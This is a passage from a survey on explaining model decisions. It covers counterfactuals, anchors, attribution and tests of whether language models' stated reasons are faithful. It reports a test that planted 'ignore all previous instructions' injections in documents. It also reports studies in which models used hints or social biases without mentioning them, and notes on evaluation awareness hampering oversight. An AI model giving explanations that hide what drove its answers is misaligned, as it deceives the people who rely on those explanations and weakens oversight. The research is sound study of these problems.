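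When Llama-3-8B checked its own answers, it was better at identifying which were correct when given only the sentences ContextCite ranked highest instead of the whole context. Answering again from those sentences alone also improved its accuracy. In another test, the researchers planted malicious instructions in the documents, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions. ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

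The method needs the probability of a given answer, which companies do not always reveal for their closed models. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) addresses cases where this probability is unavailable. It trains a surrogate for models it treats as completely closed, including GPT-4o mini, and uses the surrogate to help rank sentences. According to the paper, nobody has a true answer against which to check explanations of free-form text.

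Another way around the problem is to run the removals on a different, open model. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) tries using such a stand-in to identify which earlier material led an AI agent to call a software tool. Across five pairings of agent and stand-in, closer agreement about actions did not reliably give better attributions. Two small Granite models agreed with the agent much less often than a copy of the agent's own model, Qwen3.5-9B, did, but they ranked the correct sources higher.

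The "correct" sources here are those that outside annotators labelled as relevant. A stand-in can find them by recognising what ought to matter for the action, even if the agent relied on something else. To find out what the agent relied on, an auditor would still have to remove the sources and rerun the agent's own model.

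## What is the smallest change that would alter the answer?

A rejected loan applicant may care less about how much each feature contributed to her score than about what would have got her the loan. A counterfactual explanation is a changed input, close to the original, for which the model gives a different answer. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving these explanations to people affected by automated decisions. In their example, a lender turns down a person with an income of £30,000 and tells them that £45,000 would have been enough. This doesn't require the lender to reveal its formula or the applicant to understand it.

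The loan score is 2A + B + 3AB, where A is a steady job and B is low debt, and approval requires at least 5 points. Every possible change is easy to check with this score. The table also gives each applicant's Shapley values, with replacement values drawn from a population in which all four kinds of applicant are equally common.

| Applicant | Score | Shapley value of job status | Shapley value of debt level | Smallest change that brings approval |
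|---|---|---|---|---|
| No job, low debt | 1 | −2.125 | +0.875 | Get a job |
| Job, high debt | 2 | +1.375 | −1.625 | Reduce the debt |
| No job, high debt | 0 | −1.375 | −0.875 | Do both |

The last applicant's Shapley values could mislead her into looking for a job first. Her lack of one counts against her most, but a job alone would raise her score only to 2, which isn't enough to pass. The Shapley values explain why her score is below the average of 2.25. They don't include the pass mark or show what would happen if she changed something. The counterfactual shows what she would have to change to pass, but not which of the two features matters more.

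### Searching for the nearest approval

Wachter and colleagues look for the changed input x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, f(x′) is the model's output for the changed input x′, y′ is the desired output and d is a measure of distance. λ sets the penalty for missing y′. If λ is small, the best solution stays near x and misses y′, so the program solves the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the output is close enough to y′.

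For a neural network, the program can search using gradients, which measure how the output responds to a slight change in each input. It adjusts the input and keeps the network's weights fixed, whereas training uses gradients to adjust the weights. The search can get stuck at a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall, so Wachter and colleagues start it from several random points and keep the best result.

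Gradients don't help with a forest of decision trees, because its output is constant between thresholds and jumps at them. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) lists several alternatives. One is to sample altered inputs from ever larger spheres around the original until the model gives the desired answer. Another is to use a genetic algorithm, which recombines the most promising altered inputs over many rounds. Both methods only need to query the model, but neither can prove that there is no closer solution. A logic solver can prove this by checking whether any input within a given distance gets a different answer, but the analyst must have the model's formula.

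### What counts as small

The choice of distance measure can completely change the advice. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. For one student with an exam score of 30.5 and a grade average of 3.3, the network predicted below-average grades. They then looked for the smallest change to the student's data that would have made the prediction average.

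Ordinary straight-line distance gave an exam score of 31.2 and a grade average of 4.4, on a scale that normally stops at 4. This distance treats a one-point change the same way in both features, even though exam scores vary much more than grade averages and a point therefore means much less on the exam. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation gave an exam score of 33.0 with the same grade average.

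Minimising straight-line distance also tends to spread small changes across many features. The squared distance is 4 if one feature changes by 2 units, but only 2 if two features change by 1 unit each. The sum of absolute differences is 2 in both cases, so the search can put the whole change into whichever feature has the most effect. Using absolute differences on diabetes records, Wachter and colleagues got short explanations, for example that one woman's risk score would be 0.51 if her insulin level were 154.3.

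None of these distances measures how much effort a change takes. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) counts any change of category as 1, so by default earning a doctorate is no further away than changing occupation. Users can set their own weights.

### Several routes, some of them closed

If a lender approves anyone with either a job or a guarantor, an applicant with neither has two possible routes to approval, and she may be able to take only one of them. Mothilal and colleagues therefore built DiCE, which searches for several counterfactuals at once. It minimises

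average miss + λ₁ × average distance from the original − λ₂ × diversity

For two counterfactuals, the diversity term is 1 − 1/(1 + D)², where D is the distance between them. It is 0 if they are identical and about 0.94 if D is 3. For larger sets, it is the determinant of a table of similarities. DiCE stops penalising a counterfactual for missing the desired answer once it is safely past the model's threshold, since pushing it further would only require more of the applicant. It then tries to undo small changes to numerical features, as long as the counterfactual still gets the desired answer.

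In tests on four datasets, with up to ten counterfactuals for each person, nearly all of DiCE's counterfactuals changed the answer and differed from one another. When ten were requested on the COMPAS records, most of those from the next-best method were duplicates or did not change the answer. But DiCE's counterfactuals were further from the original input, because counterfactuals that are varied can't all be as close to it as possible.

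Many of the counterfactuals were also useless as advice. For a single 22-year-old woman with a high-school education, one counterfactual raised her predicted income above $50,000 by changing her into a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree. Another required her to marry, get a professional degree and work 57 hours a week instead of 45. An auditor might still learn something from such results, for example that the model in one COMPAS case would have granted bail if the defendant had been white.

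DiCE lets users rule out changes to particular features or limit their range. Karimi and colleagues distinguish plausible inputs, which resemble cases that really occur, from feasible actions, which the person can take. A higher credit score may be plausible, but a person can change it only through something else, such as savings. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) uses a formula much like DiCE's, with added penalties for implausible inputs and for the number of changed features.

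### When one change causes another

Karimi and colleagues mainly object that this kind of advice treats features as if each could change by itself. The applicant with low debt and no job is told that she only needs a job. If she has to buy a car on credit to get to work, her debt becomes high, her score is 2 and the lender turns her down again. The advice can also include unnecessary changes, since the applicant with high debt and no job needs only a job if her wages will pay off her debt. Karimi and colleagues prove that changing the features named in a counterfactual is generally guaranteed to work only if those features don't affect any others.

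They propose searching for the cheapest action instead of the nearest input, and counting the action's consequences. Suppose a lender approves applicants whose salary plus five times their savings comes to $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 is $25,000 short, and the nearest counterfactual is to save another $5,000. Now suppose that people's savings equal 30% of their salary plus a personal amount. The calculation has three steps:

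1. Find the applicant's personal amount: $25,000 − 0.3 × $75,000 = $2,500.
2. Choose an action to test, such as raising the salary to $85,000.
3. Recalculate what depends on it. Savings become 0.3 × $85,000 + $2,500 = $28,000, and the total is $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000.

The raise is enough. Their measure divides each change by the feature's range, and by that measure the raise is about half as large a change as saving the extra $5,000 directly.

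They also tried this on German credit records. For one 32-year-old man, the ordinary counterfactual was to wait six years. The causal counterfactual was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period. But that depends on how borrowing affects the repayment period, which they estimated with a linear regression.

The method can only be as reliable as such estimates. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, prove that if an action affects other features, no amount of data can in general guarantee that it will work for a particular person. A guarantee would require knowing the true equations linking the features, and two different sets of equations can fit every observation and experiment equally well yet imply different results for what would have happened to one individual.

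A simulation with known equations tested advice for loan applicants facing a logistic regression model. Advice that assumed linear links between features worked for only 19% of applicants. Advice based on averaging over many possible equations worked for all of them but required changes about 17% larger. With a random forest as the lender's model, even the linear assumption gave advice that worked 94% of the time. Averaging still requires knowing which features affect which, and assumes that no hidden factor affects several of them.

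Wachter and colleagues left causes out on purpose. They thought it would be extremely difficult for companies to build accurate causal models and explain them to the public. They also wanted people to be able to check their records for mistakes, and treating features as independent makes sense for that purpose. If the lender has wrongly recorded that an applicant has no job, correcting the entry doesn't change her debt.

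### Advice that expires

Following advice takes time, and the lender may retrain its model in the meantime. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, measured how often counterfactuals still work after a model changes. They trained five neural networks on each of four datasets and made 200 altered versions of each network, either by changing its training data, random starting weights or design, or by slightly altering its parameters. Counterfactuals found with Wachter and colleagues' method still worked on 52% to 68% of the altered networks, depending on the dataset.

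The networks had not changed much. For example, retraining on a resampled dataset changed only about 5% of predictions on test cases. But a search for the smallest change that alters the answer tends to stop just past the model's threshold, where even a slight change to the model can reverse the answer.

Other methods look for counterfactuals that will last. RobX moves each one towards a real case with the desired answer, until small random changes to the input make little difference. BetaRCE tests them on a set of retrained models, and APΔS tests them on copies of the network with slightly altered parameters. These are the results for two of the datasets:

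| Method | Breast cancer: still valid | Breast cancer: distance | FICO credit data: still valid | FICO credit data: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 68% | 1.16 | 52% | 0.44 |
| APΔS | 59% | 0.69 | 95% | 0.36 |
| BetaRCE | 97% | 1.86 | 98% | 0.92 |
| RobX (standard setting) | 99.9% | 1.92 | 100% | 0.96 |

On the credit data, RobX's advice always remained valid but required more than twice as much change. APΔS did well there with smaller changes than the original method, but was unreliable on the breast cancer data. Its counterfactuals remained valid under 94% of the small parameter changes it was designed for, but only 11% of retrainings from new starting weights. A guarantee against one kind of change may therefore give little protection against another. The benchmark used only neural networks and numerical features, and real lenders may update their models differently.

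*ElliCE* (2026) searches for advice that holds across an approximation of the Rashomon set, the set of all models of a given kind that fit the data almost equally well. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lets the user set the minimum average probability that a group of models must give the desired answer.

### Rules that hold the answer in place

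An anchor is the converse of a counterfactual: a rule about a few features that keeps the answer the same however the rest of the input varies. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) calls this semifactual reasoning, as in "even if her debt had been lower, the lender would still have said no."

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, define a rule's precision as the share of altered inputs satisfying the rule that get the same answer as the original. A rule A is an anchor for the input x if

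precision(A) = P(f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies A) ≥ τ

"Anchors: High-Precision Model-Agnostic Explanations" sets τ, the minimum precision for a rule, to 0.95. Among the rules that qualify, the method prefers the one that applies to the most inputs (the largest coverage). The simplest version of the search starts with an empty rule and repeatedly adds the condition that gives the highest precision. The program has to estimate precision by running the model on random inputs, so it uses most of its runs on the leading candidates.

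One model rated the sentence "This movie is not bad" as positive, and the anchor for that rating was the pair "not" and "bad". As long as both words stayed, the rating was almost always positive, even when random words of the same grammatical type replaced the others. Another model answered questions about photographs, and for one picture the anchor for the answer "dog" was the single word "What". The model also answered "dog" when asked "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?"

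In the loan example, "no steady job" is a perfect anchor for refusal, because nobody without a steady job can score more than 1. "High debt" is another, because nobody with high debt can score more than 2. Any successful counterfactual must break every perfect anchor for the original answer, so the applicant with no steady job and high debt has to change both.

Precision also depends on where the altered inputs come from. In the lender's records, everyone with a job has low debt. As an anchor for approval, "steady job" has 100% precision if the debt values come from applicants with jobs, but 50% if they come from all applicants.

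*ReasonX* (2026) confirms in its tests that requiring higher precision makes anchors apply to fewer cases. Because an anchor allows some exceptions, two anchors with opposite answers can apply to the same input. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) found such conflicts in every dataset it tested, though generally fewer for the models that predicted best.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves a broader limit. If a model could be any decision tree, however deep, an anchor for one case reveals nothing about how the model will classify others. The same holds for counterfactuals if the reader knows only that the model's output varies smoothly. Anchors become informative if the reader also knows that the tree is shallow, and counterfactuals do if the reader knows that the output cannot change too quickly.

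### Pictures and text

For photographs, the smallest change that alters the answer meets the formal definition of a counterfactual, but it usually explains nothing to a person comparing the two pictures. Wachter and colleagues point out that it amounts to an adversarial perturbation, an imperceptible change that fools an image classifier. They suspected that the altered pictures fall slightly outside the distribution of real images, and thought that counterfactuals for images would be unreliable until researchers could describe that distribution better.

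Using an image generator to make the changes can keep the results closer to real images. Atad and colleagues (2022), cited by Oh and Jin, used a generator called StyleGAN to create counterfactual chest X-rays. The result depends on the generator as well as the model, since the search can find only changes the generator can produce.

Text is easier in one respect, because a reader can see every changed word. An early method by Martens and Provost, described by Wachter and colleagues, removed words from a web page until a classifier no longer labelled it "adult". It could not add or replace words, so it could not show which missing words would have changed the label. People can remove, add or replace words in a language model's prompt, including to test whether the reasons the model gives for an answer are the real ones.

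## Can changed prompts show whether a language model's stated reasons are true?

Unlike the loan score, a language model can give reasons in words. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought, and any of them can write a justification afterwards. Both are text the model generates, and they may not match what influenced the answer. To check, a researcher gets an answer with its reasons, changes part of the prompt, and sees whether the answer changes as the reasons imply.

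Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse. Candidate A was an intelligent, compassionate 54-year-old man, and candidate B was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. Over 100 runs, the model chose B 74% of the time. It cited traits or skills in 85% of runs and age in 62%, but never gender. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, the model chose A, now a woman, 70% of the time. If gender had played no part, the model would still have chosen B more often. It still never mentioned gender, and in one explanation it now favoured A for her age and experience.

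### Planting a cue

The oldest version of the test adds a cue that should not affect the answer. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues put patterns that hinted at an answer into the answers of a prompt's worked examples, or attributed an answer to an expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their chains of thought.

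Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, measured how often this happens in reasoning models, which are trained to produce long chains of thought. The researchers added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a suggested answer from somebody the model might want to please, or information it should not have had. They then calculated

mention rate = answers changed by the hint whose reasoning mentions it / all answers changed by the hint

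Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a longer explanation is not necessarily more complete. When training rewards led models to use hints more, they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

Young tried the same six kinds of hint on 12 models whose parameters are public, including several released in late 2025 and early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each kind of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The mention rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did.

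These rates are mostly higher than Anthropic's, but it is hard to tell how much models have improved, because the rate depends on what counts as a mention. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that relied on a model's tendency to please, agreement between classifiers was barely better than chance in one comparison.

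The result also depends on whether the researcher reads the model's thinking or only its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which models followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them, words related to the hint appeared in the model's thinking but not in the answer shown to the user. In another 11.8%, they appeared in neither. Someone who read only the answers would miss the hint in about two-thirds of these cases. Young interprets the gap between thinking and answer as a sign that models suppress what they recognise. A simpler possibility is that the answer is a short summary that leaves out the hint along with most of the other reasoning.

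A single run with the hint and one without it can also differ by chance. Suppose a model chooses option C in 30 of 100 runs without a hint and in 60 of 100 with a hint that points to C. If the hint never pushes the model away from C, it changed the answer in only 30 of those 60 runs. If 24 of the 60 mention the hint, the mention rate is 40% overall but could be as high as 80% among the runs that the hint changed. Researchers can estimate the hint's effect only by running each question many times. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (October 2026) tested three small models, with 200 to 500 runs per question without a hint and as many with each of its three main hints, one of which was "A professor thinks the answer is (X)."

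Researchers can also put the cue in the reasoning itself. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted sentences into models' thinking, such as a claim that the answer should leave out Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. The inserted reasons affected the answers, but the models did not acknowledge this.

Planted cues have two weaknesses as a general test. According to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), the test works only on models that the cue misleads, and cues mislead stronger models less often. The results may also not carry over to ordinary questions. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) trained models to write reasoning that would let a reader predict their answers to altered questions. According to *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and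 colleagues, 2026), this method gained 35 percentage points on questions with planted hints but only 2 on more general benchmark questions.

### Comparing a concept's effect with the credit it gets

Matton and colleagues add nothing to the question. They measure how much each concept already in it affects the answer, and compare that with how often the explanations credit it:

1. A second language model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in the question, such as the candidates' ages, and sorts them into broad categories.
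2. It rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed and everything else the same.
3. The model under test answers each version 50 times, with explanations.
4. The researchers calculate how far each edit shifts the answers. This is the concept's effect.
5. GPT-4o reads the explanations and judges which concepts each one treats as influential. The share that credit a concept is its implied effect.
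6. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two across all the concepts in the question.

The effect of a single edit is

Σ P(y after the edit) × log[ P(y after the edit) / P(y before) ]

where the sum runs over the possible answers y. It is zero if the edit leaves the answers as they were. For the gender swap in the nursing question, it is 0.70 × log(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × log(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42. If there are several edits to one concept, the researchers average their effects. Gender's implied effect is zero, because no explanation mentioned it.

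Fifty runs give only a rough estimate of each effect, so a statistical model pools information across questions. It assumes that concepts in the same category have effects of similar size, though not necessarily in the same direction. If a language model is sensitive to gender in one hiring question, it is probably sensitive to gender in others. Estimating the final correlation also requires pooling, because a question may contain only three concepts.

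One question of this kind described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The rich man was checking the oven, and the low-income man had asked for help with measuring. The question asked which man was "generally incompetent", and the models could answer that this was undetermined.

| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: credited | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: credited | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: effect | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: credited |
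|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% | 0.03 | 55% |
| The event they were helping with | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% | 0.03 | 10% |
| Faithfulness score | 0.72 | | −0.34 | | 0.45 | |

GPT-4o nearly always answered "undetermined" and gave the question's ambiguity as its reason. But when the researchers removed the mention of the men's wealth, it often chose the man asking for help, even though the question was no clearer. Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training had taught it to avoid judging people by social group, which its explanations didn't mention. The omission was worse for GPT-3.5, which was more than twice as likely to call the man asking for help incompetent when he was the rich one but never gave wealth as a reason.

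The scores need careful interpretation. GPT-4o's three pairs of numbers have a correlation of −0.5, which pooling changes to −0.34. Claude's three effects all round to 0.03, which leaves almost no variation to correlate, so its score of 0.45 probably reflects the other questions more than this one. GPT-3.5 has the highest score here even though its explanations left out a social bias that affected its answers, so the pattern of omissions is more informative than the score.

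On 30 questions designed to expose social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical exam questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, Claude 0.30 and GPT-4o 0.34. The uncertainty ranges overlap so much that the ranking means little. In one medical case, about a young woman who had collapsed and was refusing food, her mental state on arrival affected Claude's answer more than any other concept. Claude never mentioned it but always mentioned her vital signs, which had about a fifth of the effect.

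Like removing one feature at a time, changing one concept at a time can miss facts that are each enough to produce the answer. Mayne and colleagues also found that the method produced medically inconsistent patient records when they applied it to breast cancer data.

### Predicting the next answer

If an explanation describes how a model decides, a reader should be able to use it to predict what the model will do next. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a two-phase test of this. First, a predictor, usually another language model, sees a question, the model's answer and an altered question, and predicts the model's answer to the altered question. It then predicts again after reading the explanation.

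Mayne and colleagues divide the improvement by the most that was possible:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 80% to 85%, the gain is 0.05/0.20, or 25%. To avoid unrealistic edits, the team took most of its altered questions from real data tables. For example, a description of one heart patient is paired with a description of another real patient who differs in at most two features.

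They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions with five predictors. Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11% to 37%. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because models do not always give the same answer twice. For Qwen3-32B, the measured gain was 36%, and even a predictor that knew the most likely answer to every question would have gained only 78%.

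Gains averaged 43% on diabetes records but only 6% on moral dilemmas about a car that cannot stop in time. In one dilemma, the car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, so the men died both times. Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer, and the rate was highest for the smallest models.

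This test measures fidelity more than faithfulness, since it treats the explanation as a surrogate and checks its predictions. Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one that a model from another family had written for the same answer. The gain fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which they take as evidence that models have some private knowledge of their own reasons. But roughly nine-tenths of the gain remained, so most of an explanation's predictive value came from what any capable model could say in defence of that answer.

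Karvonen and colleagues, writing in August 2026, are less encouraging. Their program searches a model's responses to real users for odd behaviour and edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, had to explain this line of code:

function randomNum(max, min) { return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min; }

With inputs of 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, typically giving 2 to 9. When "max" and "min" were renamed "a" and "b" in the program, only 1 response in 30 was wrong, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

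The researchers then turned such experiments into yes-or-no questions about whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, used as the predictor, answered them no better when also given tools that describe a model's internal activity in words. Models trained on explanations from earlier investigations wrote new explanations that helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the new explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Training models to answer the yes-or-no questions directly worked better. But after the same training, a second model predicted the first model's behaviour just as well as the first model did, so there was no sign of private self-knowledge.

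The two studies used different tasks. Mayne and colleagues asked about short lists of features, where an explanation can name the one or two that matter. Karvonen and colleagues deliberately chose unexpected behaviour, so its cause may be harder for a model to name. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models for counterfactual explanations of their own decisions and found that larger models more often named edits that worked. None of these studies reports results for the leading models of late 2026.

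### Some edits should not change the answer

All three designs depend on the edit being strong enough to matter. If a model keeps its answer after an edit, its stated reasons may be false, or the edit may have been irrelevant. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (Le, Kurniawan and Lau, 2026) gives the example of calling bacon a vegetable instead of a meat. This edit changes the meaning greatly but is irrelevant to a question that does not depend on what bacon is.

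They rate each edit by how far it should shift support between the possible answers:

| Strength | What the edit does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Rewords the text, or changes something irrelevant to the reasoning |
| 1 | Might affect the reasoning, but not enough to remove support for an answer |
| 2 | Weakens or removes support for an answer without clearly supporting another option |
| 3 | Clearly shifts support to another of the options |

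A person rated 192 edits, half of them to questions and half to chains of thought. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, rated the same edits using the same guidelines, and its ratings correlated with the person's at about 0.89. A standard measure of how far two texts differ in meaning had a correlation close to zero with the person's ratings, because it does not account for what the question asks.

Le and colleagues used this judge on an existing collection of edited chains of thought, each with a mistake added to one step. The judge gave more than half of the edits a strength of 0 or 1. Researchers in an earlier study had used these edits to test whether models changed their answers, and had expected a change even when the edit gave no good reason for one.

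The correction is to calculate the flip rate, the share of edits that change the answer, separately for each strength:

FR(s) = edits of strength s that change the answer / all edits of strength s

A model whose answers follow its reasoning should have a high FR(3) and a low FR(0), so the researchers use FR(3) − FR(0) as an overall score. On one set of school science questions, strong edits to the question changed the answers of Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, 84% of the time, and the weakest edits changed them about 15% of the time, giving a score of 68.5. For edits to its chain of thought, the rates were 29% and about 4%, giving a score of 24.7. Le and colleagues advise comparing models only on the same type of edit, since edits to questions generally have more effect at every strength.

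The four models tested were small and date from 2023 and 2024. Strong edits to chains of thought were rare, so the rates for them are uncertain, and the judge sometimes mistakes a 2 for a 3. But the weakest edits often changed more than 20% of answers, though they gave the models no reason to change them. This matters for every test in which researchers edit a question, because some of the answers that change after a planted hint might have changed after any added sentence. Researchers could account for this by measuring the effect of an irrelevant sentence and subtracting it.

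### What a mismatch proves, and what a match does not

If a cue reliably changes the answer over many runs and the explanation does not mention it, the explanation is incomplete. The reasons it gives may still have affected the answer. For example, GPT-3.5's answer may have depended on the nursing candidates' skills as well as their gender. The omission also does not show that the model is hiding anything, because the model may be unable to detect what influenced its answer.

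A match between a model's explanation and its behaviour proves less than a mismatch. Suppose a language model applies the loan score and says it approved an applicant because she has a steady job. If an auditor removes the job, the model refuses the loan, as the explanation implies. But the applicant also needed low debt, and the auditor would learn this only by editing the debt. More edits would make the test stronger but not conclusive. Le and colleagues acknowledge that a model can give reasons that fit its behaviour and still have reached the answer in another way. The rules that imitated a bail classifier without mentioning race had the same flaw.

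The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that oversight of AI systems is getting more difficult in several ways. Models that suspect they are being tested may also respond differently to artificial edits than to ordinary prompts, though this is an inference, not a finding of these studies. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that a judge in Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice in 43% of transcripts, and complains that the company gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

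## How can an explanation be checked, and how can it be fooled?

Anyone can check an explanation of the loan score, because its formula is public and short. With an opaque model, there is no such formula to check against. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that people who already knew what mattered to the model would not need to estimate it. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, but a good explanation can fail any of them and a bad one can pass.

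### Deleting the top-ranked features

In a deletion test, the researcher replaces the features that an explanation ranks highest with a neutral value and measures how far the model's accuracy falls. A steep fall supports the explanation.

The altered inputs are unlike the training data, as they are in occlusion and shuffling. Sara Hooker and colleagues measured how much this matters for a standard image network that classified 76.7% of ordinary test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new networks on photographs altered in the same way, and these reached 63.5%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs was therefore still there, and the first network failed mainly because the altered photographs looked unlike anything in its training.

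The ROAR test (remove and retrain) checks how well an explanation method ranks pixels by importance. It replaces between 10% and 90% of the pixels in every training and test picture, in order of rank, and trains new networks from scratch on the altered pictures. A good ranking should lower accuracy more than a random one. The test was applied to 18 methods on three collections of photographs. Three standard methods, which measure how the output responds to slight changes in each pixel, did worse than random rankings, although they had seemed to work in the test without retraining. Two variants that combine results from many noisy copies of a picture, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random.

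But the explanation describes the original network, not the retrained one. Like the loan model retrained without the job column, the retrained network can use whatever duplicate information is left, so accuracy may not fall until all of it is gone. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and look for sudden drops as they remove more features. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) adds that a retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. If a method removed exactly the pixels that make up a bird, the network could recognize the bird from the shape of the hole, and an excellent explanation could get a poor score.

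### Cases with known answers

Researchers can also create data in which they know which features matter. Hooker and colleagues generated 16 features, only four of which contained information about the label, and removed them according to the worst possible ranking, with the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as it would for a good ranking, but when the model was retrained, accuracy stayed level until all 12 were gone.

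They count this as a success for ROAR, but whether it is one depends on whether the ranking is meant to describe how the data were generated or what a particular model learned from them. All 16 features in their data share a source of noise. A linear model can use the 12 features labelled useless to estimate that noise and subtract it. Deleting those features then harms that model, even though a retrained model can manage without them.

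A transparent model with a known formula avoids this difficulty. Even with such models, *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) cites an earlier study in which several widely used fidelity measures gave incorrect scores. Results for one kind of model may also not apply to another. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on eight image networks and found that the methods' rankings on convolutional networks, an older design, did not reliably carry over to transformers.

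For photographs, the "known answer" is often the object's position. One common score records whether the explanation's highlight falls inside a box drawn around the object. Nishankar and colleagues found that one family of methods led on this score largely because the score had reached its ceiling, and the methods no longer looked accurate when compared with exact outlines. Scores of this kind also penalise a faithful explanation of a model that recognises boats by the water around them.

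### Rebuilding the predictions from the explanation

Selbæk and Hammer's own test, from September 2026, starts from the idea that a description of how a model uses its features should be enough to reproduce its predictions. It works as follows:

1. Express the explanation as one curve per feature, showing how far each value raises or lowers the prediction.
2. For a new case, read off the height of each curve at that case's value.
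3. Add these heights to the model's average prediction.
4. Compare the totals with the model's real predictions on held-out cases, using R², the share of the variation that the totals reproduce.

In symbols,

rebuilt prediction = average prediction + c₁(x₁) + c₂(x₂) + … + cₚ(xₚ)

The program fits only the overall level, so a sophisticated learning program cannot make up for a poor explanation. Partial dependence and accumulated local effects are already curves. SHAP and LIME give numbers for single cases, so Selbæk and Hammer sorted the cases into 20 bins by the value of a feature, averaged that feature's contributions in each bin and joined the averages with straight lines. Because LIME reports slopes, they first multiplied each slope by the distance between the feature's value and its average to get a contribution.

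If all four kinds of applicant are equally common, partial dependence for the loan score adds or subtracts 1.75 points for the job and 1.25 for debt. The rebuilt scores equal those of the best additive fit, which has an R² of 0.89.

Selbæk and Hammer prove that when features are independent, no other sum of single-feature curves has a smaller average squared error than the sum of the partial dependence curves. In the loan example, the interaction between employment and debt makes the rebuilt score 0.75 too high for one kind of applicant with a job and 0.75 too low for the other, so the errors average zero. They also average zero among applicants without a job and at each level of debt, so any change to the curves would increase the squared error.

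The proof fails when features are dependent. Suppose a model multiplies two features, x₁ and x₂, that both average zero and are almost always equal. Both partial dependence curves are flat, as in Apley's example, so the prediction rebuilt from them is the same for every case. But each Shapley value is half the gap between that case's prediction and the average prediction. In real cases x₁x₂ is close to x₁², so averaging each feature's Shapley values within bins gives a U-shaped curve, and the two curves together reproduce the predictions almost perfectly.

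Selbæk and Hammer ran the test on 13 real datasets, covering subjects such as wine quality, house values and spam, and on nine artificial designs. They used four kinds of model: random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines. These are the average R² values on the real data, first with nothing fitted and then after a regression had rescaled each curve:

| Explanation | Nothing fitted | Curves rescaled |
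|---|---|---|
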